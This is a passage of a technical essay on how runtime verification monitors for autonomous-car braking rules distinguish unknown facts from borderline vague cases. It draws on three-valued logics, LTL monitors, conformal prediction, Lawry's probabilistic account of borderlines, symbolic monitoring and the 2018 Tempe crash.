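Dubois's remedy is a two-level language. The lower level contains ordinary statements such as p, and the upper level contains statements about what is certain or possible given an agent's information. Ciucci and Dubois write □p for "p is certain" and ◇p for "p is possible", and translate Kleene's three values as follows.

| Kleene's value for p | Translation | In words |
|---|---|---|
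| 1 | □p | p is certain |
| 0 | □ not p | not-p is certain |
| ½ | ◇p and ◇ not p | p is possible and not-p is possible |

The translation explains why excluded middle seems to fail. "It is certain that p or not p", written □(p or not p), holds whatever the agent's information. But the Kleene tables give "p or not p" the value 1 only when "□p or □ not p" holds, meaning that the information settles which of the two is the case. In case A it doesn't, so the tables give ½. The tables therefore test whether the monitor has enough information about p, which is reasonable but different from testing whether "p or not p" is certain. Kleene's logic cannot express □(p or not p), because its translation puts the □ only in front of single statements and their negations.

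The braking rule, "if p, then b", has the Kleene value 1 exactly when either not-p is certain or b is certain. To have that value when a pedestrian is possible, the rule needs braking to be certain, which is a sensible standard for a car passing a van.

The new notation does not identify borderline cases either. A supervaluationist can read □p as "p is true on every precisification", and then "◇p and ◇ not p" describes the woman at the kerb. This is the same match between certainty and Fine's rule, written in different symbols. Dubois lists supervaluation among the repairs for logics of missing information. Bas van Fraassen first introduced it for another purpose, to handle sentences containing names that refer to nothing.

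Dubois's two levels separate borderline from unknown. The lower level can have more than two truth-values, with ½ meaning half-true, while the upper level describes what an agent knows. Lawry's *Probability, Fuzziness and Borderline Cases* separates them similarly by defining probabilities over three-valued descriptions of a situation, so a statement can be borderline in a description that is itself uncertain.

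### What the Kleene tables are still good for

If no truth-table can be exact for ignorance, an engineer might conclude that she should stop using the Kleene tables. Ciucci and colleagues give a reason to keep them. For any statement θ, let K₋ and K₊ be its lower and upper Kleene values, and let N and Π record whether it is certain and whether it is possible, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Then

K₋(θ) ≤ N(θ) ≤ Π(θ) ≤ K₊(θ).

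If the Kleene tables make a statement true, K₋ is 1, so N must also be 1 and the statement is certain. If they make it false, K₊ is 0, so Π must also be 0 and the statement is impossible. The tables can err only by returning ½ when the information settles the answer, as in the examples of the couple in the fog.

| Statement | K₋ | N | Π | K₊ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman or the man is on the roadway | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
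| If the woman is on the roadway, so is the man | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The woman is on the roadway and the man is not | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ciucci and colleagues state the result for bounded sets of valuations. A set is bounded if it contains one valuation where a single statement is true only if every valuation in the set makes it true, and another where it is true if any of them does. The couple's set is bounded because it includes a row with both people on the roadway and a row with neither. The Kleene values are then exact for any statement built with "and" and "or" from single statements alone, or from negated single statements alone. The first statement in the table is of this kind.

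The second amounts to "the woman is not on the roadway, or the man is", which mixes the two. It would pass Godefroid and Huth's test for formulas that don't need the exact check, because neither part occurs both with and without "not". But their test assumes that the unknown labels can take any combination of values, which is false here because the man is always ahead of the woman. An engineer should therefore check whether her atomic propositions are connected in this way before relying on the test.

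When ½ means unknown, the inequality justifies using the tables as a cautious shortcut, provided that the labels are correct. When ½ means borderline, the meaning of the inequality depends on one's theory of vagueness. Someone who accepts Fine's rule can use the Kleene tables as the same kind of shortcut. Someone who agrees with Tye that "she is on the roadway or she is not" is indefinite would say that the Kleene values for the woman in case B are already exact, and that calling the sentence true is a mistake.

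## Do runtime monitors that answer "inconclusive" merge the two?

The third verdict in runtime verification, "?", comes from work on monitoring software. There it means that the system is still running and may yet do something that settles the requirement, which is different from both unknown and borderline. Doubts like those about the patch behind the van and the woman at the kerb arise later, when engineers adapt a monitor to unreliable data or connect it to a detector.

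### The open future

Requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL) describe runs that never end, but a monitor has only the part that has happened so far. Call that part u. A continuation σ is any infinite sequence of further events, and uσ is the complete run that results. Bauer and colleagues define the verdict on a formula φ after u as follows:

- true, if uσ satisfies φ for every continuation σ
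- false, if uσ satisfies φ for no continuation σ
- "?", otherwise.

The exact semantics for partial models and Fine's rule have the same form, but they use completions and precisifications, respectively, instead of continuations. The same "?" can therefore result from several possible futures, several possible facts or several possible meanings.

Under this definition, a monitor gives its final verdict as early as possible. Bauer and colleagues illustrate this with the formula "next false", which requires something impossible at the second step. Some other methods wait for an event before rejecting the formula, but this monitor returns "false" before reading any events.

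### A monitor for the braking rule

With one-second time steps, the braking rule is "always (not p, or b, or next b)", where p is "a pedestrian is on the roadway ahead" and b is "the car is braking". Bauer and colleagues show how to turn any LTL formula into a small machine with three possible outputs.

The procedure starts with the formula and its negation, which here says that at some moment there is a pedestrian and the car brakes neither then nor in the next step. It translates each into a Büchi automaton, a machine that reads infinite traces and accepts those that satisfy its formula. It then checks, for every state of both machines, whether the machine could accept any infinite trace from that state. If the trace so far cannot bring the formula's machine to any such state, the requirement can no longer hold and the verdict is false. If it cannot bring the negation's machine to any such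 state, the requirement can no longer fail and the verdict is true. Otherwise the verdict is "?". Finally, the procedure runs the two machines side by side and merges states that behave identically.

For the braking rule, three states remain.

| State | Output | Next state if the car brakes | Next state if p holds and the car doesn't brake | Next state if p is false and the car doesn't brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
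| Clear: no braking is due | ? | Clear | Due | Clear |
| Due: a pedestrian was there one step ago and the car did not brake | ? | Clear | Violated | Violated |
| Violated | false | Violated | Violated | Violated |

No state outputs "true", since the car may still fail to brake for a later pedestrian. At ten steps per second the machine needs twelve states, ten of which count down the second. In the worst case, the machine's size grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, so the implementation by Bauer and colleagues builds the final machine piece by piece as the trace arrives.

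The table has no column for a hidden patch of road. Each step of a trace is a set of atomic propositions, and p is either in the set or not. To use this monitor in case A, an engineer must record the patch as empty or occupied. If she records it as empty, the machine stays in "Clear" and outputs "?". If she records it as occupied and the car keeps going, the output is false one step later. She has the same two options for the woman in case B. The monitor would also output "?" on an empty country lane, so a "?" in the log is not evidence that anything was hidden or borderline.

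### Four verdicts

Some requirements get no verdict except "?", however long the monitor runs. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) gives the example "every request eventually gets an acknowledgement". The paper splits "?" into "presumably true" and "presumably false", depending on whether the formula would hold if the trace ended at that point.

An ended trace has no next step, so the engineer must choose what "next b" means at the end. The strong version of "next" makes the statement false there, and the weak version makes it true. With the strong version, the braking monitor outputs "presumably true" in the state "Clear" and "presumably false" in "Due". The "presumably false" output is a useful warning that the car has to brake now. With the weak version, the monitor outputs "presumably true" in both states, so the warning disappears.

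Neither version's verdict reflects the evidence for p. If a faulty detector reports a pedestrian who isn't there, the monitor outputs "presumably false", just as it would for a real pedestrian.

### What an observer does not know

Bollig uses "?" in a wider sense, in which part of the present may be hidden from the observer as well as the future. At each step, the record omits the propositions that the observer can't see, so an observer who can't see p gets the same record whether or not p holds. The verdict is true only if the requirement holds on every run of the system model that fits the record.

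An observer can learn a hidden fact later. One of Bollig's example systems repeats a routine signal and may have an error that the observer can't see. Two steps after the error, it switches permanently to a different signal, so the observer then knows that an error occurred. In another of his systems, the signals after an error are the same as those before it, so the observer never finds out.

Case A fits this scheme if the engineer treats p as hidden while the van blocks the view. Case B fits only on Williamson's theory of vagueness. Every proposition in Bollig's model is true or false at every step, so the engineer can get a "?" for the woman only by declaring that p is true or false and that no observer can tell which. Fine would object that p is neither true nor false in case B.

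### Lost, damaged and misordered events

Taleb, Hallé and Khoury (2023), in *Uncertainty in runtime verification*, survey what goes wrong when a monitor receives an unreliable trace. They list ten causes. Five are deliberate:

- access controls
- anonymisation
- random noise that somebody adds to protect privacy
- dropping events when a system is overloaded
- sampling.

The other five are accidental:

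- corrupted data
- faulty logging code
- imprecise measurements
- a mismatch between the terms of the requirement and the recorded data
- failures in distributed systems.

They also sort the damage into eight types. The road examples below are illustrations of them.

| What has happened to the trace | Example on the road |
|---|---|
| One event is missing at a known place | The camera's frame numbers jump from 211 to 213 |
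| An event is corrupt, and the monitor can detect this | A frame fails its integrity check |
| An unknown number of events are missing at a known place | The camera link drops out, and the frames have no numbers |
| Events are missing without any sign | The detector's list omits a person behind the van |
| Events are corrupt without any sign | The detector reports a post where a person is standing |
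| An event is one of a known set | Rain on the lens leaves open whether a figure is on or off the roadway |
| An event may or may not have occurred | A faint radar echo may have come from a person |
| Two events occurred in an unknown order | The car braked and a pedestrian stepped out within the same log entry |

None of the work in the survey deals with events that go missing without any sign, and Taleb and colleagues say that no monitor could always recover from this. Case A is an example if the detector returns only a list of the people it has found. To output "?" about the van, a monitor needs another component to report that part of the road is out of view.

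Vagueness is not among the ten causes, and the survey's closest examples are unknowns. One is a sensor that reports 20 °C, give or take half a degree, when the requirement depends on whether the temperature is above 20 °C. The threshold is exact, and a better thermometer would normally settle the question. Another is a log message, "Error reading resource", that programmers use for both disk and network failures, when the requirement concerns only disks. The unclear wording is in the log, not the requirement, and anyone who knew which device had failed could tell whether the requirement applied.

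The mismatch between requirement and data is the closest in structure to a borderline case. A requirement may concern two numbers when the log contains only their sum, much as the braking rule concerns "the roadway" when the car has measured a distance in centimetres. But the two numbers had definite values before they were added, whereas "on the roadway" never had a definite value in the woman's case.

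This follows from how the survey describes uncertainty. It treats an unreliable trace as a degraded copy of a perfect one, so uncertainty is whatever information the copy has lost. In case B the car has the woman's position to the centimetre, so no information is lost and the account does not apply.

### Sets of verdicts and fifth values

Several methods in the survey do more than return a single "?". Taleb and colleagues' own method replaces an uncertain event with the set of all events that could have occurred and runs the ordinary monitor on each possible trace.

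Suppose the car passes the van without braking, and the next step shows an empty road and still no braking. If the patch was empty, the braking monitor is in "Clear" and outputs "?". If it was occupied, the monitor is in "Violated" and outputs false. The result is the set {?, false}. If the road had been seen to be empty throughout, the result would have been {?}, so an engineer reading the log can tell that something in the past is in doubt as well as the future.

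Taleb and colleagues suggest treating the fraction of possible traces with a given verdict as an indication of how likely that verdict is. Here the fraction is one half, because one of the two traces contains a violation, but far fewer than half of all parked vans have a pedestrian behind them. The fraction counts every possible trace equally. Other monitors in the survey learn from past runs how probable each hidden state is, and report the probability that the system has met the requirement.

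Other methods add verdicts. A monitor by Joshi, Tchamgoue and Fischmeister keeps the four values true, false, presumably true and presumably false, and outputs "?" only when an event has been lost. Chai and Schlingloff, in *System Monitoring with a Five-valued LTL*, also use five values, to cover both an unknown future and an inaccurate observation, and tried their method on a railway case. A monitor by Ferrando and Malvone returns "undefined" when no continuation of the trace can show satisfaction or violation, because the observer can't tell certain propositions apart.

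So runtime verification already uses different symbols for two meanings of "?", the open future and the missing observation. The survey mentions that one group has left finer distinctions between kinds of knowledge gaps and disagreements to future work, but it contains no verdict for a borderline case. If an engineer fed the pair "p or not p" into Taleb and colleagues' monitor for the woman at the kerb, the output would be {?, false}, as it was for the van.

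### A band of risk

Some monitors use "inconclusive" for a middle range of probabilities, which looks more like a borderline region. In *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*, Van der Maas and Junges (2025) consider systems that move between states with known probabilities, while the monitor receives only an observation from each state. In their example, a car is on a dry road, on an icy road or off the road, and the sensor reads "icy" in the last two cases.

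The risk of a trace is the probability that the car is now off the road, given the readings. After the readings "dry, icy", the risk is 1/10. The readings "dry, icy, icy" have probability 11/20. The probability of getting them and ending with the car still on the ice is 9/40, which leaves 13/40 for ending off the road. The risk is therefore 13/40 divided by 11/20, which is 13/22 or about 59%.

The engineer sets two risk thresholds. A trace is unsafe above the higher one, safe below the lower one, and inconclusive in between. With thresholds of 5% and 50%, "dry, icy" is inconclusive and "dry, icy, icy" is unsafe. Van der Maas and Junges require a correct monitor to raise an alarm for every unsafe trace and for no safe one. For an inconclusive trace it may raise an alarm or not, so "inconclusive" describes the trace and is never the monitor's output. This freedom can make a monitor easier to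 build, but someone reading the alarms can't tell which ones came from inconclusive traces.

A risk of 10% reflects ignorance about where the car is. The edges of the band may be as arbitrary as the edges of "tall", but the car is either off the road or not, except when it has two wheels on the verge. A programmer could, however, put a different kind of number into the same band. With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8, the tracker's probability of 0.42 for a man in fog and the woman's degree of 0.42 would both be inconclusive.

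### Between the sensor and the proposition

All these monitors receive their propositions ready-made. A road-scene detector typically returns a list of boxes, each with a category and a confidence score, and drops boxes that score below a cutoff. A tracker follows the boxes from frame to frame, another program computes positions, and a rule converts each position into true or false. Any of these steps can erase the difference between unknown and borderline, and sometimes all signs of doubt.

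A threshold erases a borderline case by forcing an answer. Suppose the detector finds the woman at the kerb with a score of 0.97. The monitor then gives the verdict "satisfied" under the centre rule and "violated" under the footprint rule. Either way, the log contains a plain value, as it would for a man by the shop fronts or a man in the middle of the lane. A threshold can also erase the borderline case long before the drive, when people label the training data. If one of three people labels an image of such a scene "on the roadway" and the other two label it "not on the roadway", a team that takes a majority vote discards the disagreement and trains its network on "not on the roadway".

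A detector's list leaves out unknowns, such as the patch behind the van. It also leaves out a person detected with a score of 0.48 if the cutoff is 0.5. Engineers can partly fix this with an occupancy grid, a map that divides the road into small squares and marks each as free, occupied or unobserved. A program can then leave p without a value whenever the unobserved area is large enough to hide a person. This works for case A, where the sensors' geometry shows which squares are out of view, but not when the detector has overlooked somebody in plain sight.

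A cautious programmer can also erase the distinction between unknown and borderline. Suppose she notices that the centre rule is arbitrary near the kerb, and leaves p without a value for anyone whose centre is within 30 centimetres of the line. This is more honest than forcing an answer, but a missing value already means that part of the road is out of view. The monitor now outputs "?" for both the woman and the van. Because the car's planner slows down for a better look whenever p has no value, it does so even for the woman, who is already in full view.

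### Prediction sets, fuzzy rules and image distances

Newer perception monitors replace the hard cutoff with softer methods. A popular one is conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a classifier's scores into a set of labels that contains the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Engineers run the classifier on labelled images that it has not trained on and compute an error score for each. In the simplest version, the error score is one minus the score that the classifier gave the correct label. With 99 such images and a target of 90%, the cutoff is the 90th smallest error score. For a new image, the set contains every label whose error score is no higher than the cutoff.

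Suppose the cutoff is 0.7. For a man in the middle of the lane, the classifier gives "on the roadway" 0.97 and "not on the roadway" 0.03. The error scores are 0.03 and 0.97, so the set contains only "on the roadway". For the woman at the kerb, the classifier gives 0.35 and 0.65. The error scores are 0.65 and 0.35, both below the cutoff, so the set contains both labels and the monitor can output "?".

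The guarantee holds only on average over scenes like those in the calibration images, and it concerns the label a labeller wrote. If a third of labellers would put the woman on the roadway, a well-trained classifier should give that label a score of about a third even with a perfect view. A smear in the rain, as in case C, may get the same scores because the classifier can't see where the feet are. Both scenes then produce the same two-label set. The margin that Hoxha and colleagues subtract in their driving monitor serves a similar purpose for a physical quantity. Merging unknown and borderline does no harm there, because a comparison between a distance and a threshold has no borderline cases.

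A monitor with fuzzy rules has the opposite weakness. In a rule such as "if someone is on the roadway and the car is not braking, raise the alarm", each condition holds to some degree, and the monitor often combines conditions joined by "and" by taking the lower degree. The woman is on the roadway to degree 0.42 and the car is not braking to degree 1, so the alarm has strength 0.42. This preserves the borderline case until a programmer adds a cutoff to decide whether the car should act.

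Now suppose a man of the same width is in fog, and the tracker can only place the centre of his body within 30 centimetres of the kerb line, on either side. He may be wholly off the road or wholly on it, so the degree to which he is on the road could be anything from 0 to 1. If the monitor uses the middle of the range as his position, the alarm has strength 0.5, and the log entry looks like one for a person standing astride the kerb in full view. A careful design could carry the whole range through the rules, but a monitor that accepts one number per input cannot represent it.

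The embedding-based temporal logic of Kapoor and colleagues uses no detector and instead compares the camera image with reference images. An engineer using it here would collect reference images of pedestrians on the roadway and calibrate a distance below which p counts as true. The woman's image would probably be at a middling distance from the references, as some images in their gripper example were, and the threshold would make p either true or false. An image of a parked van would be far from all the references, so p would be false. Rain would also change the distance, even if no one moved.

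The table shows what each design would probably do with the three cases if engineers built it in the plain form described here.

| Design | A: patch behind the van | B: woman astride the kerb | C: smear in the rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector and centre rule | p false | p false | Depends on the estimated position |
| Conformal prediction set | No box, so no set | Both labels, "?" | Both labels, "?" |
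| Fuzzy rules | Degree 0 | Degree 0.42 | Degree at the estimated position |
| Distance to reference images | p false | True or false by threshold | True or false by threshold |

The four designs handle Case A worst. None of them detects the uncertainty, because they assess only what is in the image and the uncertainty is about what the image doesn't show. A monitor that added an occupancy grid to the prediction sets would output "?" in all three cases. This would be safer, but it would completely merge unknown and borderline.

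### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause was the safety operator looking at her phone instead of the road, and it also criticised Uber's handling of safety. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a timeline of what the car's software computed before the impact. At about 44 miles an hour, the car would cover roughly 110 metres in 5.6 seconds.

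| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, a laser scanner) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then alternating with "other" | Alternating between standing still and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
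| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the car's path |

Herzberg was clearly a pedestrian, not a borderline case, even though the software's label for her kept changing and a person pushing a bicycle has something in common with a cyclist. She was walking, and Czarnecki and Salay's working definition of a pedestrian is a person within a road who is neither riding nor inside a vehicle. Any bystander close enough to see her would have said so. The facts and the concept were both settled. The software used "other" for an object it could not place, so that entry is an unknown, while "vehicle" was a definite but wrong answer.

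The software also mishandled her movement. It predicted an object's path from its past positions, but stopped using those positions whenever the object's classification changed. It treated an object without a history as stationary. This is the closed-world assumption again, applied to speed, because the software treated a lack of usable information about her movement as information that she was not moving. The investigators also found that the design did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

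Only one entry in the timeline resembles case B. At 1.5 seconds before the crash, the software placed her partly in the car's path, and someone whose position the car has measured can be more or less in the path. The software had a workable plan to steer around her. Three tenths of a second later she was fully in the path and the plan no longer worked. The software then delayed emergency braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do because false alarms were common. When the delay ended, the crash was 0.2 seconds away.

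Suppose a monitor had been checking the braking rule using this software's classifications. The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, so if the monitor had treated anything without that label as not a pedestrian, p would have been false throughout and the verdict would have been "satisfied" at every step. Under the open-world assumption, "other" would have left p without a value, and the verdict would have alternated between "satisfied" and "?" as the label changed. That is a little better, because a verdict that keeps changing as the same object approaches is a warning. A rule about any object in the road would not have depended on the classification, but it would still have needed a correct prediction of where she was going.

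### Should a requirement contain vague words at all?

An engineer may object that case B is a fault in the requirement. Formal methods exist to replace vague phrases like "on the roadway" with exact conditions, and a monitor should only be given exact ones. If the requirement defines "on the roadway" as having the centre of the body past the kerb line, the woman is off the roadway and no borderline case remains. Every "?" about the present then means that information is missing.

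Much of runtime verification supports this. In one example by Bauer and colleagues, the propositions are that a program has started a new thread and that it has finished its initialisation. These are events inside a computer, and whether a thread has started is not a matter of degree, so it was reasonable for the field to develop its verdicts without a place for vagueness. The advice is also good for positions on a road, and the rules of Chouai and colleagues for driving relations show that engineers can follow it on a large scale.

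It is harder to follow for "pedestrian", which has no complete definition. A detector learns the word from labelled images, and the labellers had to decide whether to count a child on a toy car or a man half out of a taxi. An exact formula that uses the detector's output depends on those decisions. Even the centre rule requires a kerb line, and on streets with a lowered kerb at a driveway, or a cycle track level with the pavement, engineers would first have to decide what counts as the roadway.

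Even once the rule is exact, a safety team would want to know which cases were borderline before, though the objection assumes nobody needs to. The centre rule is a stipulation, and the people who chose it may want to move the line after seeing how often pedestrians stand astride the kerb with a car approaching. If the monitor has recorded each of these cases as a plain "false", they will have to go back to the raw positions to find out how often this happens.

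## How could a monitor report both?

A monitor could distinguish unknown from borderline by listing every status (true, borderline or false) that a statement may have, given what the monitor has observed. Such a list is called a possible-status set here. It is an illustration built for this reference, not a published method.

### Seven answers instead of three

Let d be how far a person's leading foot reaches past the kerb edge, in centimetres, with negative numbers on the pavement side. Suppose a safety team decides that "a pedestrian is on the roadway" is false if d is 0 or less, true if d is 30 or more, and borderline in between. The woman in case B has a footprint that overlaps the road by 25 centimetres, so her d is 25 and she is a borderline case. (The three candidate lines from earlier gave a borderline zone twice as wide. Both widths are inventions.)

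The monitor collects the statuses of all values of d consistent with its sensor readings into one of seven possible sets. If the sensors place the foot between 5 and 25 centimetres, every value is in the borderline zone, so the set is {borderline}.

| What the sensors leave open | Possible-status set | Output of a three-valued monitor |
|---|---|---|
| d from −40 to −10 | {false} | false |
| d from 45 to 70 | {true} | true |
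| d from 5 to 25 | {borderline} | ? |
| d from −20 to 10 | {false, borderline} | ? |
| d from 20 to 60 | {borderline, true} | ? |
| Two rival detections, at −20 and at 80 | {false, true} | ? |
| d from −20 to 50 | {false, borderline, true} | ? |

A three-valued monitor outputs "?" for five of the seven, including a woman in plain view whose status it has fully determined and a figure about whom it has no useful information.

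No single interval can produce {false, true}, because every interval that reaches from the pavement to 80 centimetres also contains the borderline zone. The set needs two separate explanations, such as a radar echo that came either from a person in the lane or from the reflection of someone on the pavement. The patch behind the van in case A can also produce it if the van hides only a part of the lane well away from the kerb, since either nobody is there or somebody is clearly on the roadway. If the van hides the kerb too, a person might be astride it, so the set contains all three statuses.

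When the monitor treats two sensors as reliable, it can keep only the values that both allow. It should do this with the distances before it converts them to statuses. Suppose the camera allows 20 to 60 centimetres and the radar allows −20 to 10 centimetres. Both ranges include distances with the status "borderline", but no distance fits both, so at least one sensor is wrong. The monitor should report a fault whenever the ranges don't overlap.

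The monitor should not merge rival detections with Lawry and Dubois's compromise rule, which turns a conflict between "true" and "false" into "borderline". With that rule, the monitor would log a person at the kerb for the detections at −20 and 80, although neither detection placed anyone there.

### Carrying the sets through time

The requirement "no pedestrian is ever on the roadway" joins "not p" at every step with "and", where p is "a pedestrian is on the roadway". In the strong Kleene tables, an "and" statement has the lowest value among its parts, with borderline ranked between false and true. The monitor combines two sets of truth values by applying the table to every pair with one value from each set and collecting the results.

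| Step | Status of p | Status of "not p" | Status of the requirement so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {false} | {true} | {true} |
| 2 | {borderline} | {borderline} | {borderline} |
| 3 | {false, true} | {true, false} | {borderline, false} |

At step 3 there are two possibilities. If the person is off the roadway, the lowest value so far is "borderline", from step 2. If the person is on the roadway, the lowest value is "false". The result is {borderline, false}.

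The set no longer contains "true", so clean satisfaction is already out of the question, and later steps can't bring it back because "and" never goes up. A three-valued monitor outputs "?" at steps 2 and 3, and an engineer who reads that may still hope for "satisfied". The extra information costs little memory, since the monitor for this requirement has to remember only the latest set. ("True" in the last column means that the requirement has held so far. The open future needs its own mark in the log, as in some of the five-valued monitors.)

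The same method gives different entries for the three cases at the kerb. The car does not brake in any of them, so the braking rule holds at that step exactly when "not p" does.

| Case | Status of p | Status of the braking rule |
|---|---|---|
| A: hidden patch in the middle of the lane | {false, true} | {true, false} |
| B: woman astride the kerb | {borderline} | {borderline} |
| C: smear in the rain | {false, borderline, true} | {true, borderline, false} |

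The entry for case A assumes that the monitor also has an occupancy grid.

### Probabilities over three statuses

A possible-status set doesn't show how likely each status is. In *Borderlines and Probabilities of Borderlines*, Lawry (2015) adds this information by spreading probability over assignments that give each statement one of three values (true, borderline or false). The lower belief in a statement is the probability that it is true, and the upper belief is the probability that it is not false. The gap between them is the probability that the statement is borderline.

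Suppose a tracker places the woman's foot between −12 and 48 centimetres, with every position equally likely. Of those 60 centimetres, 12 are off the roadway, 30 are in the borderline zone and 18 are on the roadway. The probabilities are therefore 0.2 for false, 0.5 for borderline and 0.3 for true, which makes the lower belief 0.3 and the upper belief 0.8.

| Situation | True | Borderline | False | Lower belief | Upper belief | Average of the two |
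|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foot anywhere from −12 to 48 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| Rival detections at −20 and 80, equally likely | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Foot at exactly 25 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The two beliefs coincide for the rival detections because neither position is borderline, and all the doubt is about the scene. In the last row, the beliefs differ as much as possible, although the woman's position is not in doubt.

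The last pair, 0 and 1, is easy to misread. In Dempster–Shafer theory, a widely used way of reasoning with incomplete evidence, a lower value of 0 and an upper value of 1 stand for complete ignorance. Lawry points out that his pairs have exactly the same mathematics as that theory if the assignments follow Fine's rule instead of the Kleene tables. The log has to record which reading applies, because two engineers using the same interface could take "0 and 1" to mean "we know nothing" and "we are certain that it is borderline" respectively.

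The average in the last column merges the two notions again, since it is 0.5 for the rival detections and for the woman alike. In *Probability, Fuzziness and Borderline Cases*, Lawry shows that this average has a use all the same. Suppose the only uncertainty is about how sharply to read the words, so that the possible assignments form a chain from the vaguest to the sharpest, and none turns another's "true" into "false". Then the averages obey the rules of fuzzy logic, with "and" taking the lower number and "or" the higher. An average x also fixes both beliefs:

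lower = max(0, 2x − 1), upper = min(1, 2x).

The fuzzy monitor gave the woman a degree of 0.42. On this interpretation, her lower belief is 0 and her upper belief is 0.84, so there is an 84% chance that she is borderline, a 16% chance that she is clearly off the roadway, and no chance that she is clearly on it. This claim is much more definite than "0.42 on the roadway", and a labelling team could check it. The interpretation doesn't apply to a man in fog who may be wholly on or wholly off the road, because "true" and "false" cannot both belong to such a chain.

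### Learning that something is borderline

Lawry's framework represents new information as a constraint that limits a statement to a set of possible values. This constraint is the published counterpart of a possible-status set. The agent discards every assignment that breaks the constraint and rescales the probabilities of the rest, as in ordinary conditional probability. For the foot between −12 and 48 centimetres, suppose a second sensor rules out "false". The remaining assignments have a total probability of 0.8, so the lower belief rises from 0.3 to 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and the upper belief rises to 1.

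Lawry illustrates the method with two dice. "The higher score is about 3" is true if the higher score is 3, borderline if it is 2 or 4, and false otherwise. Someone who learns only that the statement is borderline can narrow the 36 possible throws down to 10. Two of these add up to 5, and five add up to 4, 5 or 6. If "about" works the same way for the sum, the lower belief that the sum is about 5 is 1/5, and the upper belief is 1/2.

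Lawry then lets the agent be unsure how loosely to take "about". On the looser reading, the statement is borderline when the higher score is 1, 2, 4 or 5, which covers 20 throws instead of 10. His calculation keeps the two readings equally likely after the agent hears "borderline". By his own rule for updating, the looser reading should become twice as likely as the stricter one, because it produces that report twice as often. The correction matters when learning from human labellers, because a labeller who marks a scene as borderline gives evidence about both where the pedestrian is and how widely that labeller draws the borderline zone.

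### When doubts at different steps are connected

A monitor that works out its sets step by step can miss a definite violation. Suppose the car must brake if somebody is on the roadway and must not brake otherwise. A person stands still for two steps, and at each step conflicting detections put them at −20 or at 80. The car brakes at step 1 but not at step 2. Since only one of those positions is on the roadway, the car broke the rule at one of the two steps, but neither step on its own shows a definite violation.

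At each step, the set for the rule is {true, false}, and combining the two sets gives {true, false} again. But if the figure is on the roadway, the car broke the rule at step 2, and if it is on the pavement, the car broke the rule at step 1, so the correct result is {false}. The sets don't record that the figure was in the same place at both steps.

*Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez) keeps such facts by giving each missing input a name and calculating with the name, as in school algebra. In the paper's first example, a monitor checks that the last three readings of a computer's load add up to at most 15. The first reading is missing but must be between 1 and 5. The next three are 4, 5 and 7.

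| Reading | Total, calculated with intervals | Total, with the missing reading called x |
|---|---|---|
| missing | 1 to 5 | x |
| 4 | 5 to 9 | x + 4 |
| 5 | 10 to 14 | x + 9 |
| 7 | 12 to 20 | 16 |

At the fourth reading, the first one drops out of the total. The interval method adds 7 to a total between 10 and 14, then subtracts something between 1 and 5. This gives 12 to 20, as though the missing reading could have been 1 when it was added and 5 when it was subtracted, so the verdict is "?". In the algebra, x cancels and leaves 16, which is a definite violation. The same reasoning applies to the stationary figure. If x now stands for "the figure is on the roadway", the car kept the rule at step 1 only if x, and at step 2 only if not x, so it can't have kept it at both.

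To reach a verdict, the monitor passes everything it has collected to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions. If no values of the unknowns both fit the observations and make the requirement true, the monitor can discard "true", and it can discard "false" in the same way.

The monitors of Kallwies and colleagues have no borderline status, because each of their comparisons is either true or false. An engineer could add one by asking the solver three questions instead of two: whether d can be 0 or less, whether it can be between 0 and 30, and whether it can be 30 or more. The answers give the possible-status set. For a compound requirement, she would write one formula for "clearly kept" and another for "not clearly broken", and ask about both together to preserve the connections between steps.

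### How much the monitor has to remember

The drawback of algebra is that the formulas grow. A car that meets a new unknown at every step would collect thousands in a few minutes, but its onboard monitor has limited memory. Kallwies and colleagues therefore look for ways to shorten the formulas without losing any conclusions.

One of their examples has two yes-or-no signals, one starting at "no" and the other at "yes". At each step, an unknown input either flips both signals or leaves both alone. The signals therefore always differ, but a naive monitor would store a longer formula at each step. A monitor can instead replace the whole past with one new unknown, v, and store only "the first signal is v, the second is not v".

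They call a monitor sound if every conclusion it draws about the present step follows from the full record, and perfect if it also draws every conclusion that follows. They prove that a monitor can be perfect with a fixed amount of memory when all the data are yes-or-no values, or when all the data are numbers that the monitor only adds and multiplies by constants.

Exact monitoring with bounded memory is impossible in general when a requirement mixes the two by comparing numbers. In the paper's counterexample, a monitor keeps two running totals of the same unknown inputs but weights the inputs differently in each. The possible pairs of totals form a polygon that gains two sides with every input, so its exact description grows without limit. A monitor for the kerb is also mixed because it compares a distance with 0 and 30. Its designers may have to accept a sound approximation that sometimes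 leaves a status open even though the full record would rule it out.

The approximation did well in practice. Kallwies and colleagues tested their program on two kinds of recording, the first from road tests of a car's exhaust emissions. When a fifth of the readings were uncertain by up to 7% either way, the algebraic monitor and the interval method each gave the right verdict on both test drives. When readings were missing, neither method could reach a verdict unaided. But the algebraic monitor could also use assumptions, such as that the car's speed changes little from one reading to the next, and with these it reached the right verdict when up to 4% of the readings were missing.

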